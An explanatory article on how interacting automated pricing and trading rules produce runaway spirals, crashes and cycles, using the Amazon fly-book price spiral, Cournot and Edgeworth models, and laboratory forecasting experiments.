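# Runaway feedback loops among interacting automated pricing and trading systems

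## How did two ordinary pricing rules price a book at $23.7 million?

Many sellers and traders leave their pricing to software. An online shop may run a program that checks rivals' prices and undercuts them, and a trading firm may run one that buys or sells within a fraction of a second of other firms' trades. When several such programs react to each other, each change can trigger further changes. Prices may then climb far beyond anything a buyer would pay, fall almost to nothing, or swing up and down without settling. This can happen even when every program works exactly as its owner intended and no owner wants the result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another among the ways groups of AI agents can become unstable.

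One of the simplest cases on record involves two booksellers and a reference work about flies.

### The fly book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. The book was published in 1992 and was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen at first suspected a joke, but the two sellers of new copies, "profnath" and "bordeebook", were established businesses with thousands of customer ratings each. A day later, both were asking nearly $2.8 million. Eisen began to follow the page and described what happened in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

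Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to undercut it. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen inferred both multipliers from the listings. The second showed that the pricing was automated, because the ratio was the same to six decimal places after both prices had changed, and no one pricing by hand would produce that.

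If bordeebook's price at the start of a round is b, profnath sets its price at 0.9983b, and bordeebook then raises its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983b, or about 1.2684b. Each round therefore raises the price by about 26.8 percent, and n rounds multiply it by 1.2684 to the power n. The price doubles about every 2.9 rounds (ln 2 / ln 1.2684), or roughly every three days.

Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011) gives bordeebook's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95. Starting from that price, a reader can check the two rules against the prices people saw.

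| Round | profnath's price, calculated | bordeebook's price, calculated | bordeebook's price, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 | nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 5 | $5,680,526 | $7,217,614 | – |
| 10 | $18,651,742 | $23,698,698 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten rounds, the calculated price differs from the real peak by about $42, which rounding in the multipliers can explain. The close match suggests that nobody changed either price by hand during the climb and that no third seller affected it.

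Nobody recorded the starting price. If it was an ordinary $50, the price would have taken about 55 rounds to reach its peak, or roughly eight weeks at one round a day. It would have passed $1,000 after about 13 rounds and, after 45, reached the level at which Eisen's colleague found it. Growth of this kind is easy to overlook until the increases become very large. The tenth round in the table added $5 million.

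Eisen said he could only guess why the sellers chose these rules. Profnath's is easier to explain, because a seller with a copy in stock wants to be the cheapest, but by no more than necessary. Bordeebook's is harder to explain, because a buyer can see the cheaper copy on the same page. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not own the book, but had copied the listing and was relying on its strong customer ratings to attract an order. On this account, it asked about 27 percent more than the going price so that it could buy the book from someone else if an order came and still make a profit.

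A bookseller's account of the trade makes the guess more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Dan Gregory of Between the Covers, a rare-book firm that prices by hand, described two shortcuts for sellers who know little about their stock. They can ask slightly less than everyone else, or slightly more to imply a better copy or a better shop. Gregory's *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (2011) reports that sellers had automated both methods with programs that repriced each book several times a day.

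The price peaked on 18 April, and something outside the loop ended the climb. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Eisen inferred that somebody had noticed. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, reported the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. The old multipliers would have taken bordeebook's price from $134.97 to about $171, $217 and then $275, so one of the sellers may have changed its rule or typed in a price by then. By the time Adweek looked, profnath had no copy left and bordeebook was asking $976.98.

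### Reaction rules and feedback

Each of the two sellers was using a reaction rule, which sets one system's price or trade from what other systems have just done. Either rule is harmless on its own. Against a shop that holds its price at $50, profnath's rule gives about $49.92 and bordeebook's gives $63.53, and both prices stay there. The runaway occurs only when the two rules react to each other, because each price change then causes another.

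The loop gain measures how much one full round of reactions multiplies a small change. For the fly book it was 1.2684, so an extra dollar on bordeebook's price became an extra $1.27 a day later. As Eisen observed, when two sellers set their prices by multiplying each other's, prices rise with each round if the product of the two factors exceeds one. Other kinds of rule need a more general condition.

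The fly book is a case of positive feedback, in which a change triggers reactions that push further in the same direction. "Positive" refers only to the direction of the push, and the effect can be ruinous. Under negative feedback, a change triggers reactions that push the other way, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Negative feedback usually steadies a system, but it can be too strong. Suppose a price is $1 above its normal level, and traders' combined reactions push it down by $1.50, leaving it 50 cents too low. The next round, in the same proportion, leaves it 25 cents too high, and the disturbance dies away. If the first push is $2.20 instead, the price lands $1.20 too low, then $1.44 too high. The loop gain in this second market is −1.2. The minus sign means that the direction flips every round, and the size, above one, means that each swing is larger than the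 last.

Loops of these kinds can produce a spiral, a crash or an oscillation. A spiral is a movement in one direction, up or down, that reinforces itself until something outside the loop stops it, as profnath's reset did. A crash is a fast downward spiral.

Simple pricing rules can easily create a downward spiral. In the experiment reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), each participant designs a pricing algorithm that competes with another participant's for 50 rounds. In each round, the seller with the lower price sells one unit. An algorithm can follow different instructions after winning and after losing a sale. If both participants tell their algorithms to undercut after a loss, the loser of each round cuts its price, and the price keeps falling until it reaches a floor. Gregory described the same pattern among used books, many of which end up at a penny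 while the sellers make their money from the shipping charge.

How quickly this happens depends on how often the rules run. Two sellers who both used profnath's multiplier would cut the price by about 0.34 percent a round, and would need some 204 rounds to halve it. That is almost seven months at one round a day, but under nine days at one round an hour. (The loop gain here is slightly below one. This loop does have a resting point, but the resting point is a price of zero.)

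Oscillation can come from negative feedback that is too strong, as in the example above. It can also come from rules that undercut in small steps and then jump back to a high price once the low one is no longer worthwhile. Economists call the second pattern an Edgeworth cycle.

### From posted prices to trading

A reaction rule describes what a system does, whether or not that is sensible. Economists compare it with the best response, which is the price or quantity that earns a firm the most given what its rivals are doing now. If every buyer takes the cheapest copy and the rival asks $50, the best response is to ask just under $50, as long as the book cost the seller less than that. Profnath's rule is close to this at ordinary prices. But it kept running at $18 million, where it was far from the best response because the seller would have earned more by asking whatever a biologist was willing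 to pay.

Booksellers react to prices that others post, while systems in financial markets react mostly to prices that other people's trades have moved. The strength of a feedback loop in these markets therefore depends on how far a trade moves the price. Much of the trading goes through market makers, traders who continually offer to buy and sell and earn the difference. A market maker might offer to buy a share at $99.95 and sell it at $100.05, making ten cents on each pair of trades. The more of these offers there are near the current price, the greater the market's liquidity, meaning how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much. Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. If a sale of 10,000 shares pushes the price from $100 to $99.50, its impact is half a percent. If half the market makers withdraw their offers, the same sale may push the price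 down by one percent or more. A reaction rule that was safe in the morning can therefore become part of an unstable loop by the afternoon if liquidity falls, even if the rule itself is unchanged.

Borrowing adds another link to the feedback loop. Leverage means holding a position larger than one's own money, usually with a loan, which magnifies both gains and losses. The borrower pledges collateral, which the lender can sell if its value no longer exceeds the debt by a required margin. Suppose a trader holds $100 of an asset against an $80 loan, and the lender requires collateral worth at least 1.25 times the debt. If the asset falls 5 percent, to $95, the trader must sell $20 worth to repay part of the loan, leaving $75 of the asset against $60 of debt. The 5 percent fall has forced the sale of about a fifth of the holding, whatever the trader thinks the asset is worth. If that sale lowers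 the price enough to push other borrowers below their own limits, they must sell too.

### An interaction failure and a single-system error

Loops of this kind differ from a more familiar sort of accident, in which one system contains an error. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through an automated router, a program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the loss to Knight's own code (summarised in SEC 2013). In 2005 the firm had moved a section of the router's code, which broke a function that it no longer meant to use but had left in place. In July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, and certain orders then triggered the broken function. Because the router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer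 orders.

The two kinds of failure differ in whether they depend on other systems reacting. Knight's router would have flooded the market with orders even if no other system had reacted, because it failed to count its own trades. The booksellers' price spiral would have stopped at once if either seller had kept its price fixed.

Safety engineers have long known that accidents can happen without any part failing. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signal as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both performed correctly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson conclude that safety is a property of the whole system and that inspecting each part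 separately cannot establish it.

The lander had a single design team that could have examined the whole system, but no one team oversaw both profnath's and bordeebook's pricing. Either seller could have prevented the absurd price with a ceiling, the "sanity check" that Eisen found missing, but neither could have discovered the loop by studying only its own rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that when AI agents deal with each other across company boundaries, such failures "do not decompose across individual agents", and controls have to address the whole set of interacting agents. The paper is about agents built on large language models, but the same problem arose here with two one-line multiplication rules.

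In practice, a software fault can be hard to distinguish from a feedback loop. One Friday evening in December 2014, hundreds of items on Amazon's British site sold for a penny each because of a fault in RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts sellers' prices automatically. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* reported a software error. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) also called it a glitch, but described a self-reinforcing loop that drove prices down to a penny and cost some businesses as much as $30,000. The two descriptions are compatible because a faulty price from one tool becomes an input for every working rule that follows that price. When many competing shops use the same tool, one company's bug can look like a price war from outside.

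A strange price alone is weak evidence of a loop. It might come from two repricing programs, a typing error, or a seller who wants to keep a listing open without selling anything. Eisen could identify a loop because he watched two prices for more than a week and saw the same two ratios between them every day.

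## Which combinations of pricing rules are unstable?

Each of the two booksellers set its price as a fixed multiple of the other's, so multiplying the two factors was enough to show that their prices would run away. Most reaction rules also contain a fixed part, such as a cost or a list price, and many markets have more than two sellers. A similar test covers these cases as long as the rules are linear, meaning that each extra dollar on a rival's price changes the seller's own price by a fixed amount.

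### Two sellers

The two rules have the form p₁ = a₁ + s₁p₂ and p₂ = a₂ + s₂p₁, where a is the fixed part of each rule and s, the slope, is how much a seller adds to its price when its rival adds $1. At a resting point, neither rule would change either price. If something then pushes p₂ up by $1, seller 1 raises its price by s₁ dollars, and seller 2 responds with a price s₁s₂ dollars above its resting point. The loop gain is therefore the product of the two slopes. Prices return to the resting point if this product is between −1 and 1. The fixed parts affect only where prices settle.

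A seller that charges its most profitable price follows a pricing rule with a small slope. Suppose a shop charges p₁, its rival charges p₂, and the shop sells 70 − 2p₁ + p₂ units that cost it $10 each. Its profit is (p₁ − 10)(70 − 2p₁ + p₂), which is highest where 90 − 4p₁ + p₂ = 0, or p₁ = 22.5 + 0.25p₂. If the rival faces the same costs and demand, both prices settle at $30. If the rival then charges $40 by mistake, the shop raises its price only to $32.50, and the rival's next price is about $30.63, so the loop gain is one sixteenth.

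The same holds for ordinary linear demand in general. If a shop loses b sales for each dollar it adds to its own price and gains d sales for each dollar its rival adds, its best response has a slope of d/(2b). When both shops raise their prices by a dollar, each normally loses some sales, so d is smaller than b. The slope is then below a half and the loop gain is below a quarter.

A rule that sets a price as a multiple of a rival's price has no such anchor, because it includes neither cost nor sales. Rising costs can't keep the price from falling, and lost customers can't keep it from rising. Suppose seller A matches seller B's price, while B charges 25 percent more than A. The loop gain is 1.25, and prices run away. If B instead gives equal weight to its old rule and to a list price of $60, its rule becomes 30 + 0.625p, where p is A's price, and both prices settle at $80. A loop with a gain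 slightly below one is also stable, but its prices can settle far above the list price. If B gives the list price only a quarter of the weight, the gain is 0.9375 and both prices settle at $240, because a loop with gain g multiplies the fixed part of the rule, here $15, by 1/(1 − g), which is 16.

### Many firms

With three or more firms, a change can travel round several loops at once. To keep track of them, put the slopes in a table, or matrix, with a row for each firm's reactions and a column for each firm it reacts to. Some patterns of deviation keep their shape through a round of reactions and change only in size. If all firms are identical and each price is $1 too high, for instance, all of them will still be off by equal amounts after the next round. The factor by which a round multiplies such a pattern is an eigenvalue of the matrix. Nearly every disturbance is a mixture of these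 patterns, and after enough rounds the one with the largest factor dominates. The market settles if every eigenvalue is below one in size, ignoring the sign. (Two sellers who move at the same time have eigenvalues of plus and minus the square root of s₁s₂, so the test gives the same answer as before.)

The classic example is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. In 1960 Theocharis considered firms that all choose at the same time, each picking the output that would maximize its profit if its rivals repeated their last output. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz set out the calculation in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*.

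Suppose the price is $130 minus total output, and each unit costs $10 to make. A firm's best response is to subtract its rivals' total output from 120 and produce half the result. It therefore cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit its rivals make, so the slope is −1/2. If one firm makes a unit too many and another a unit too few, both errors halve in the next round. But if all n firms make a unit too many, each responds to n − 1 extra units from its rivals and makes (n − 1)/2 units too few in the next round. The eigenvalue for this pattern is −(n − 1)/2, which is −0.5 for two firms, −1 for three and −1.5 for four.

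The table shows the output of each firm when all of them start four units above the resting point.

| Round | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 34 | 28 |
| 1 | 38 | 26 | 18 |
| 2 | 41 | 34 | 33 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 26 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 40.25 | 34 | 44.25 |
| 5 | 39.9 | 26 | 0 |
| 6 | 40.1 | 34 | 60 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 26 | 0 |

Output converges with two firms, oscillates forever with three, and swings more and more widely with four, until the calculated output is negative in round 5. Output can't be negative, so all four firms stop producing. Each firm then plans as if it had the market to itself and makes 60 units. Their combined output oversupplies the market, and they all stop again.

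Palander had published the general condition for stability before Theocharis, in Swedish in 1939: the number of rivals times the slope must be less than one in absolute value. Neither worked out what happens once outputs reach zero. Cánovas and colleagues showed that with five or more firms with equal costs, almost every starting point leads to the alternation at the bottom of the table. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, proved that with linear demand and any mix of constant unit costs, firms using best responses end up either at the equilibrium or in a two-period cycle.

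Firms that set prices face no such threshold. By the same argument about lost customers, each firm's slopes add up to less than a half, however many rivals it has, and no eigenvalue can exceed the largest of these sums. The number of firms matters in Theocharis's market because each firm tries to correct the entire shared error by itself.

Whether adding competitors destabilizes a market depends partly on whether the firms all use the same rule. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) reports that when firms decide in different ways, adding competitors can make the market more stable. But variety does not always help. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* models firms that switch between Theocharis's rule and more sophisticated ones, and finds the stability threshold of three firms "quite robust". When the alternative is a fully rational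 rule, the threshold depends on how much the necessary information costs.

### Slower adjustment, delay and the order of moves

Firms can also avoid overshooting through partial adjustment, in which a firm moves only a fraction f of the distance from its present output to its best response. *Stability analysis of heterogeneous oligopoly games of increasing players with quadratic costs* (2021) shows, for one such firm, that the matrix entry for the firm's own output becomes 1 − f and its other slopes are multiplied by f. If all firms adjust this way, an eigenvalue m becomes 1 − f + fm. The eigenvalue that can destabilize Theocharis's market becomes 1 − f(n + 1)/2, which stays above −1 if f is below 4/(n + 1). Four firms therefore settle if they move less than 80 percent of the way, nine firms if they move less than 40 percent, and 99 firms if they move less than 4 percent.

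Partial adjustment slows a positive-feedback spiral, which gives somebody more time to notice it, but the price still has no limit. If m is above one, then 1 − f + fm equals 1 + f(m − 1), which is above one for any positive f. If sellers A and B, with their loop gain of 1.25, update at the same time, prices grow by an average of about 11.8 percent per update and double roughly every six updates. If each moves only a tenth of the way, prices eventually grow by about 1.2 percent per update and double roughly every 59 updates.

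Delay makes overshooting worse because firms keep correcting an error after it has gone. *Nash Equilibrium and Robust Stability in Dynamic Games* (2010) analyses Cournot firms that adjust partially and react to delayed information. In a simple calculation for Theocharis's market, nine firms know their own current output but see their rivals' output one update late. This delay lowers the largest safe adjustment from 40 to 25 percent. A two-update delay lowers it to about 17 percent.

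Updating more often can therefore destabilise a market even if nobody changes a rule. If the nine firms update once an hour, use figures that are an hour old, and move 20 percent of the way each time, their outputs settle. If they switch to half-hourly updates but the figures still take an hour to arrive, their information is two updates old. Moving 20 percent of the way now produces growing swings, so the firms need to take smaller steps for their outputs to settle. In a positive-feedback spiral, delay only makes each round longer, while more frequent updates speed up the growth.

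Stability also depends on whether firms move simultaneously or take turns. Liu and colleagues note that Cournot firms reach the equilibrium if they take turns. In the four-firm market above, total output starts at 112, and the equilibrium is 96. If all four firms move simultaneously, the total falls to 72 in one round. If they move one after another, the first cuts its output from 28 to 18, the second sees that cut and goes only to 23, and the total after all four have moved is 93.25. But taking turns doesn't help when the loop gain between two sellers is above one, as it was for the fly book's sellers, who took turns.

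A market will settle whatever the order of moves, and despite any limited delay, if the largest eigenvalue is below one when recalculated using the absolute value of every slope. The profit-maximising price-setters pass this stricter test, as do two Cournot firms, but three or more Cournot firms fail it.

### Floors, ceilings and resets

A floor or ceiling changes the loop gain only at the limit. In a positive-feedback spiral, the price reaches the limit and stays there. If negative feedback is too strong, the limit stops the swings from growing further, as the floor at zero does for the four Cournot firms.

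Undercutting rules produce a repeating cycle when they combine a price floor with a reset. Suppose two sellers take turns undercutting each other by 10 percent, starting from $50, and neither will go below $20. Under these rules alone, the price would fall to $45, then $40.50, and stop at $21.52 after eight cuts. If the sellers also return to $50 when the next cut would go below the floor, the price jumps back to $50 on the ninth move and the pattern repeats every nine moves. This pattern has the shape of an Edgeworth cycle, but here fixed instructions produce it without any strategic reasoning.

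### A test with human forecasters

Economists have long studied negative feedback through the cobweb model, which they first applied mainly to farm products such as pigs and corn. Farmers must decide how much to produce before they know the price. If they expect a high price, they produce more, and the extra supply lowers the price. When they expect a price that is $1 too high, they produce s extra units, where s is the slope of supply, and the price falls by s/d dollars, where d is the slope of demand. If farmers expect the last price to repeat, the loop gain is −s/d, so the market settles when supply responds less to price than demand does.

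In an asset market, the feedback from expectations is positive, because traders who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up. In February 2003, Heemeijer, Hommes, Sonnemans and Tuinstra ran an experiment at the University of Amsterdam to compare markets with positive and negative feedback. They described it in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004) and in the journal article *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009). The 78 participants, in thirteen groups of six, forecast a price for 50 periods and earned up to half a euro for each accurate forecast. They did not see the price formula or one another's forecasts.

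In the six cobweb groups, the price was 20/21 × (123 − the average forecast). In the seven asset groups, it was 20/21 × (the average forecast + 3). Both formulas included a small random term and had a resting point of 60. If everyone had forecast the last price, the loop gain would have been −0.952 in the cobweb groups and +0.952 in the asset groups, and deviations from 60 would have halved about every 14 periods in both.

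In most of the cobweb groups, the price settled near 60 well before the tenth period. In the asset groups, participants' forecasts quickly moved close together, but the price drifted slowly above and below 60, and in most groups it had not settled by the end. *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) gives the example of an asset market in which participants agreed on a price of around 30 within two or three periods.

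The linear test can account for much of this difference once it includes the forecasting rules people used. After a few periods, many participants in the cobweb groups seem to have averaged the latest prices with their own last forecasts, which is a form of partial adjustment. Moving forecasts halfway to the latest price changes the gain from −0.952 to 0.024, which removes almost all of the error in one period. In the asset groups, the same habit would raise the gain from 0.952 to 0.976 and slow the return to 60.

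Participants in the asset groups also followed trends, forecasting that the latest price change would continue. In a cobweb market, price swings grow if everyone forecasts the last price plus more than a fortieth of the last change. In the asset market, everyone can add the whole of the last change and the price will still settle, after swings that last about 29 periods each and shrink by about half each time. Hommes concludes that trend-following survives under positive feedback because the forecasts nearly come true. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports that participants in the asset groups added 0.67 of the last change on average, but that a market of identical forecasters who did only that would settle faster than most of the real markets did. No single rule explains everything, and Hommes gets a better match from a model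 in which people switch between four rules according to how well each has worked.

In *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008) tested how much the size of the gain matters. The asset market did not settle when only the best forecaster in each period was paid, or when participants were told the exact formula. With the gain reduced from 0.95 to 0.67, all six groups converged very fast. In one of them, a participant entered an extremely high forecast in round 25, and the price was back at its resting point a few rounds later.

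In an earlier experiment, people had to forecast prices two periods ahead, with no upper limit on their forecasts. Prices rose to almost 16 times the asset's underlying value. This may be because someone who extends a trend over two periods adds the last change twice. In the linear test, if everyone does so at a slope of 0.95, the price keeps moving further from the underlying value.

Experiments that collect only forecasts leave out the orders that real traders place. In *Bubble Formation and (In)efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments*, Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz had some participants choose how much to buy or sell. Prices moved further from the underlying value than in the markets with forecasts alone.

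Language models can reproduce the pattern too. In 2024, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the 2003 experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Both followed trends under positive feedback but not under negative feedback. In the negative-feedback (cobweb) market, the price took about 25 periods to settle with GPT-3.5 and 10 to 15 with GPT-4. Under positive feedback, the price swung widely and slowly with GPT-3.5, but soon settled slightly above 60 with GPT-4. When GPT-4 could recall its reasoning from only one earlier period, it failed to converge in either kind of market.

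### A test on electricity prices

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) applies the same kind of analysis to a proposal that households pay the current wholesale price of electricity, which in much of the United States changes every five minutes. Many economists favour real-time pricing because customers would use less power when it is scarce.

In the model, the grid operator doesn't know how customers will respond to a price, so it assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one. It sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit needed. Suppose the price is 1 percent too high. Customers cut their use by a percentage equal to their price elasticity of demand. The operator sees the lower demand and reduces the price until producers would supply only that much. How far the price must fall depends on the producers'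 price elasticity of supply. The loop gain is therefore minus the customers' elasticity divided by the producers'. Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market is stable if the absolute value of this ratio is below one at every price.

A stable market can still be volatile. Random changes in demand can make supply fluctuate by up to a constant times 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the largest value of the ratio. This limit is five times as high when θ is 0.9 as when it is 0.5, and fifty times as high when θ is 0.99.

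They then simulated a day of five-minute prices in a market with an average demand of about 4 gigawatts. In one simulation, nearly all demand responded to the price, and volatility was 51.12 times its level without real-time pricing. In another, most demand did not respond, and volatility was 2.33 times that level. In both cases, the formulas for cost and demand give a ratio of 2 for the responsive customers. Including the customers who ignore the price lowers the ratio at average demand to roughly 1.85 in the first simulation and 0.6 in the second. These customers therefore help to steady the price, so a pilot scheme with a few households could work well even if a national one would not.

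This evidence is weaker than that from the Amsterdam experiments because it comes from a model rather than a working grid. The model leaves out limits on power lines and generators, and it assumes that the operator never learns how customers respond. Roozbehani and colleagues did try better forecasts, based on demand in several past intervals. When the ratio was above 1.05, these forecasts could not make the market settle from every starting point, though for ratios up to about 3 they could still make it settle from points near the equilibrium.

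### Where the linear test fails

The difference between those two limits, 1.05 and 3, shows a general weakness of the method. Eigenvalues describe only the response to a small disturbance. If the slopes are different further from equilibrium, a market can recover from every small shock but not from a large one. A stable market can also be mistaken for an unstable one. In one of Roozbehani and colleagues' examples, the elasticity ratio reaches 2 at some prices, yet the market is stable because part of the demand is fixed.

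Even a market that passes the test can swing widely before it settles. Suppose seller B halves its pricing error in each round, while seller A carries over half of its own error and adds ten times B's. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but a $1 error in B's price puts A's price $10 off for two rounds before A's error starts to shrink. If a $10 move triggers forced selling or a switch to another rule, the original eigenvalues no longer describe the market.

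The test also assumes that the slopes stay the same. But the Amsterdam participants changed their forecasting rules in response to the feedback they encountered, and in financial markets the slopes change with liquidity.

Repricing software poses a more basic problem because it usually follows if-then rules, which can make a price jump. The two sellers with a $20 floor have slopes of 0.9 whenever they undercut, so the loop gain is 0.81. Their prices keep moving forever because of the jump back to $50, even though a loop gain below 1 would suggest that they settle.

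## Why can competitors' prices cycle without ever settling?

Prices can also cycle when sellers pursue profit without any instruction to jump back to a high price. The economist F. Y. Edgeworth explained how in an 1897 article in Italian, which he republished in English in 1925.

### Edgeworth's argument

In 1883 Bertrand showed that two sellers of an identical product would undercut each other until the price equalled their cost. Edgeworth considered sellers who can't supply the whole market. When the cheaper seller runs out, the remaining buyers must buy from the more expensive one, so a seller can still earn something at a high price.

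*Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets* (Fonseca and Normann, 2013) describes a laboratory market built around this idea. In one version, 300 simulated buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 100 for it. Two sellers can each produce 250 units at no cost. The seller with the lower price therefore sells 250 units, and the other sells the remaining 50.

If both sellers charge 100, each sells 150 units and earns 15,000. A seller that drops to 99 earns 24,750, and undercutting remains profitable over a wide range of lower prices. But at a price of 20, selling all 250 units earns only 5,000, the same as charging 100 to the 50 leftover buyers. Below 20, charging 100 earns more. Once one seller returns to 100, the other can raise its price to 99, and the undercutting starts again.

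No pair of prices can last. If both sellers charge the same price and it is below 33, either would earn more by raising its price to 100. If the shared price is above 33, either would earn more by undercutting the other. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller can raise its price to just below its rival's, and the rival then has a reason to change its price too.

Sellers stop undercutting at a price that depends on their capacity. With n sellers of capacity k each, m buyers and a top price of P, that price is P(m − (n − 1)k)/k. Two sellers with a capacity of 175 each would stop at about 71. If each had a capacity of 300, either could serve every buyer, and the price would fall to zero.

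Fonseca and Normann had people play the sellers, in groups of two or three. The standard one-shot theory predicts that sellers with a capacity of 250 will choose prices at random, averaging about 33 per unit sold, while a full Edgeworth cycle would average 60. Across the capacities tested, average prices fell as capacity rose, but by less than the one-shot theory predicts, and Edgeworth's account fitted the data better. Cycling was weaker at high capacities, but Edgeworth's account still described behaviour fairly well when each seller could serve the whole market.

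Edgeworth's sellers, however, each set a price as if the other's will stay the same, and each is wrong in every round. One might expect more far-sighted sellers to stop cycling.

### A cycle between rational firms

*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) showed that prices can cycle even when sellers are far-sighted. Its model has two firms with identical products, equal costs and no capacity limits. The firms take turns setting a price, and each price lasts two periods, until that firm's next turn. The firm with the lower price gets all the customers, and if their prices are equal, the firms split the customers.

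Each firm follows a reaction rule that depends only on its rival's current price. The rule may specify a single price or a probability for each of several prices. Two such rules form a Markov perfect equilibrium if neither firm could increase its long-run profit by changing its rule, whatever price its rival is charging. The best response in the previous section counts only current profit, but these firms also consider every later reaction.

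The paper's numerical example has seven possible prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. Multiplying them by six gives whole dollars from $0 to $6. At a price of p dollars, 6 − p customers buy, and production costs nothing. A single firm serving the whole market would earn $5 at $1, $8 at $2, $9 at $3, $8 at $4 and $5 at $5, so the monopoly price is $3.

In one equilibrium, a firm whose rival charges from $1 to $5 undercuts it by $1. If the rival charges $0, the firm either stays at $0 or jumps to $5. The table shows one cycle, starting with firm A at $0 and firm B about to move.

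| Period | Move | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B raises its price to $5 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | A sets $4 | $8 | $0 |
| 3 | B sets $3 | $0 | $9 |
| 4 | A sets $2 | $8 | $0 |
| 5 | B sets $1 | $0 | $5 |
| 6 | A sets $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 7 | B stays at $0 or raises its price to $5 | $0 | $0 |

A cuts its price in period 4, instead of matching B at $3 and sharing the monopoly profit, because B's rule is to undercut a price of $3. Matching would earn A $4.50 for one period and then nothing. Maskin and Tirole call this kind of mistrust "a self-justifying attitude".

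At $0, both firms want prices to go back up, but each wants the other to raise its price first, because the first to do so will be undercut. In the table, B goes first and earns $14 over the cycle, while A earns $16.

A would wait if it were certain that B would raise its price, but would raise its own price at once if it were certain that B never would. In equilibrium, each firm therefore decides at random whether to raise its price or wait. When firms care about future profit almost as much as present profit, the chance of raising the price is 70 percent per turn. At that probability, waiting and raising are equally attractive. A firm that waits has a 70 percent chance of gaining $2 by going second, worth $1.40 on average. It also has a 30 percent chance that its rival waits too, which costs it two periods of average profit, or about $4.67, for an average loss of $1.40.

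Neither firm makes an error at any point in this cycle, because each predicts the other's rule correctly and could not do better by changing its own. A repeating price pattern therefore does not prove that a seller or its software has malfunctioned.

The cycle is also fairly profitable. The two firms together average about $4.67 a period, a little over half the $9 a monopolist would earn. Maskin and Tirole proved that in any equilibrium where both firms use the same rule, are patient and can change prices in small enough steps, each firm earns at least about a quarter of the monopoly profit.

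Nakano (2026), in *Re-examining Edgeworth's "Field of Competition"*, argues that Maskin and Tirole's cycle is a different idea from Edgeworth's, because their cycle is an equilibrium, while Edgeworth described movement in a market that has none. This matters for whether more capable sellers would stop cycling, since better foresight might change how Edgeworth's sellers behave, but Maskin and Tirole's sellers already have that foresight.

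### The same market can also settle

Maskin and Tirole found another equilibrium with the same customers and costs, in which both firms charge $3 forever. A firm that sees its rival at $3 or more sets $3. If the rival drops to $2, the firm responds with $1. At $1 the firms reach another standoff, which ends when one of them goes back to $3.

The threat of this short price war keeps the price constant. A firm that stays at $3 earns $4.50 a period, or $13.50 over three periods. If it cuts to $2, it earns $8 in the first period, then nothing while its rival charges $1, and nothing in the period when it returns to $3. Undercutting therefore costs it $5.50.

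The constant price can differ from the monopoly price. With small enough price steps and patient firms, it can be any lower price that yields more than four sevenths of the monopoly profit, or any higher price that yields more than two thirds of it. In the example, these prices range from about $1.04 to $4.73.

Both firms' costs, demand and patience are not enough to predict whether the price will cycle or where it will settle, because the outcome also depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Maskin and Tirole offer a way to choose between the equilibria. If the firms could always agree to abandon an equilibrium for one that both preferred, the only symmetric equilibrium to survive would be the constant monopoly price. On that reasoning, a cycle suggests that the firms have not fully coordinated.

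Prices can also cycle outside the simple two-firm model. *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices* searched by computer for equilibria in more realistic markets and found cycles in many of them, including some with three firms, differentiated products or limited capacity.

### Captive customers

A more recent explanation starts from the fact that some customers don't compare prices. *Competitive Price Cycles* (Fischer, Martin and Schlag, 2025), a CESifo working paper, models sellers who take turns setting prices for customers with different amounts of information. Captive customers buy from one seller without looking at the others.

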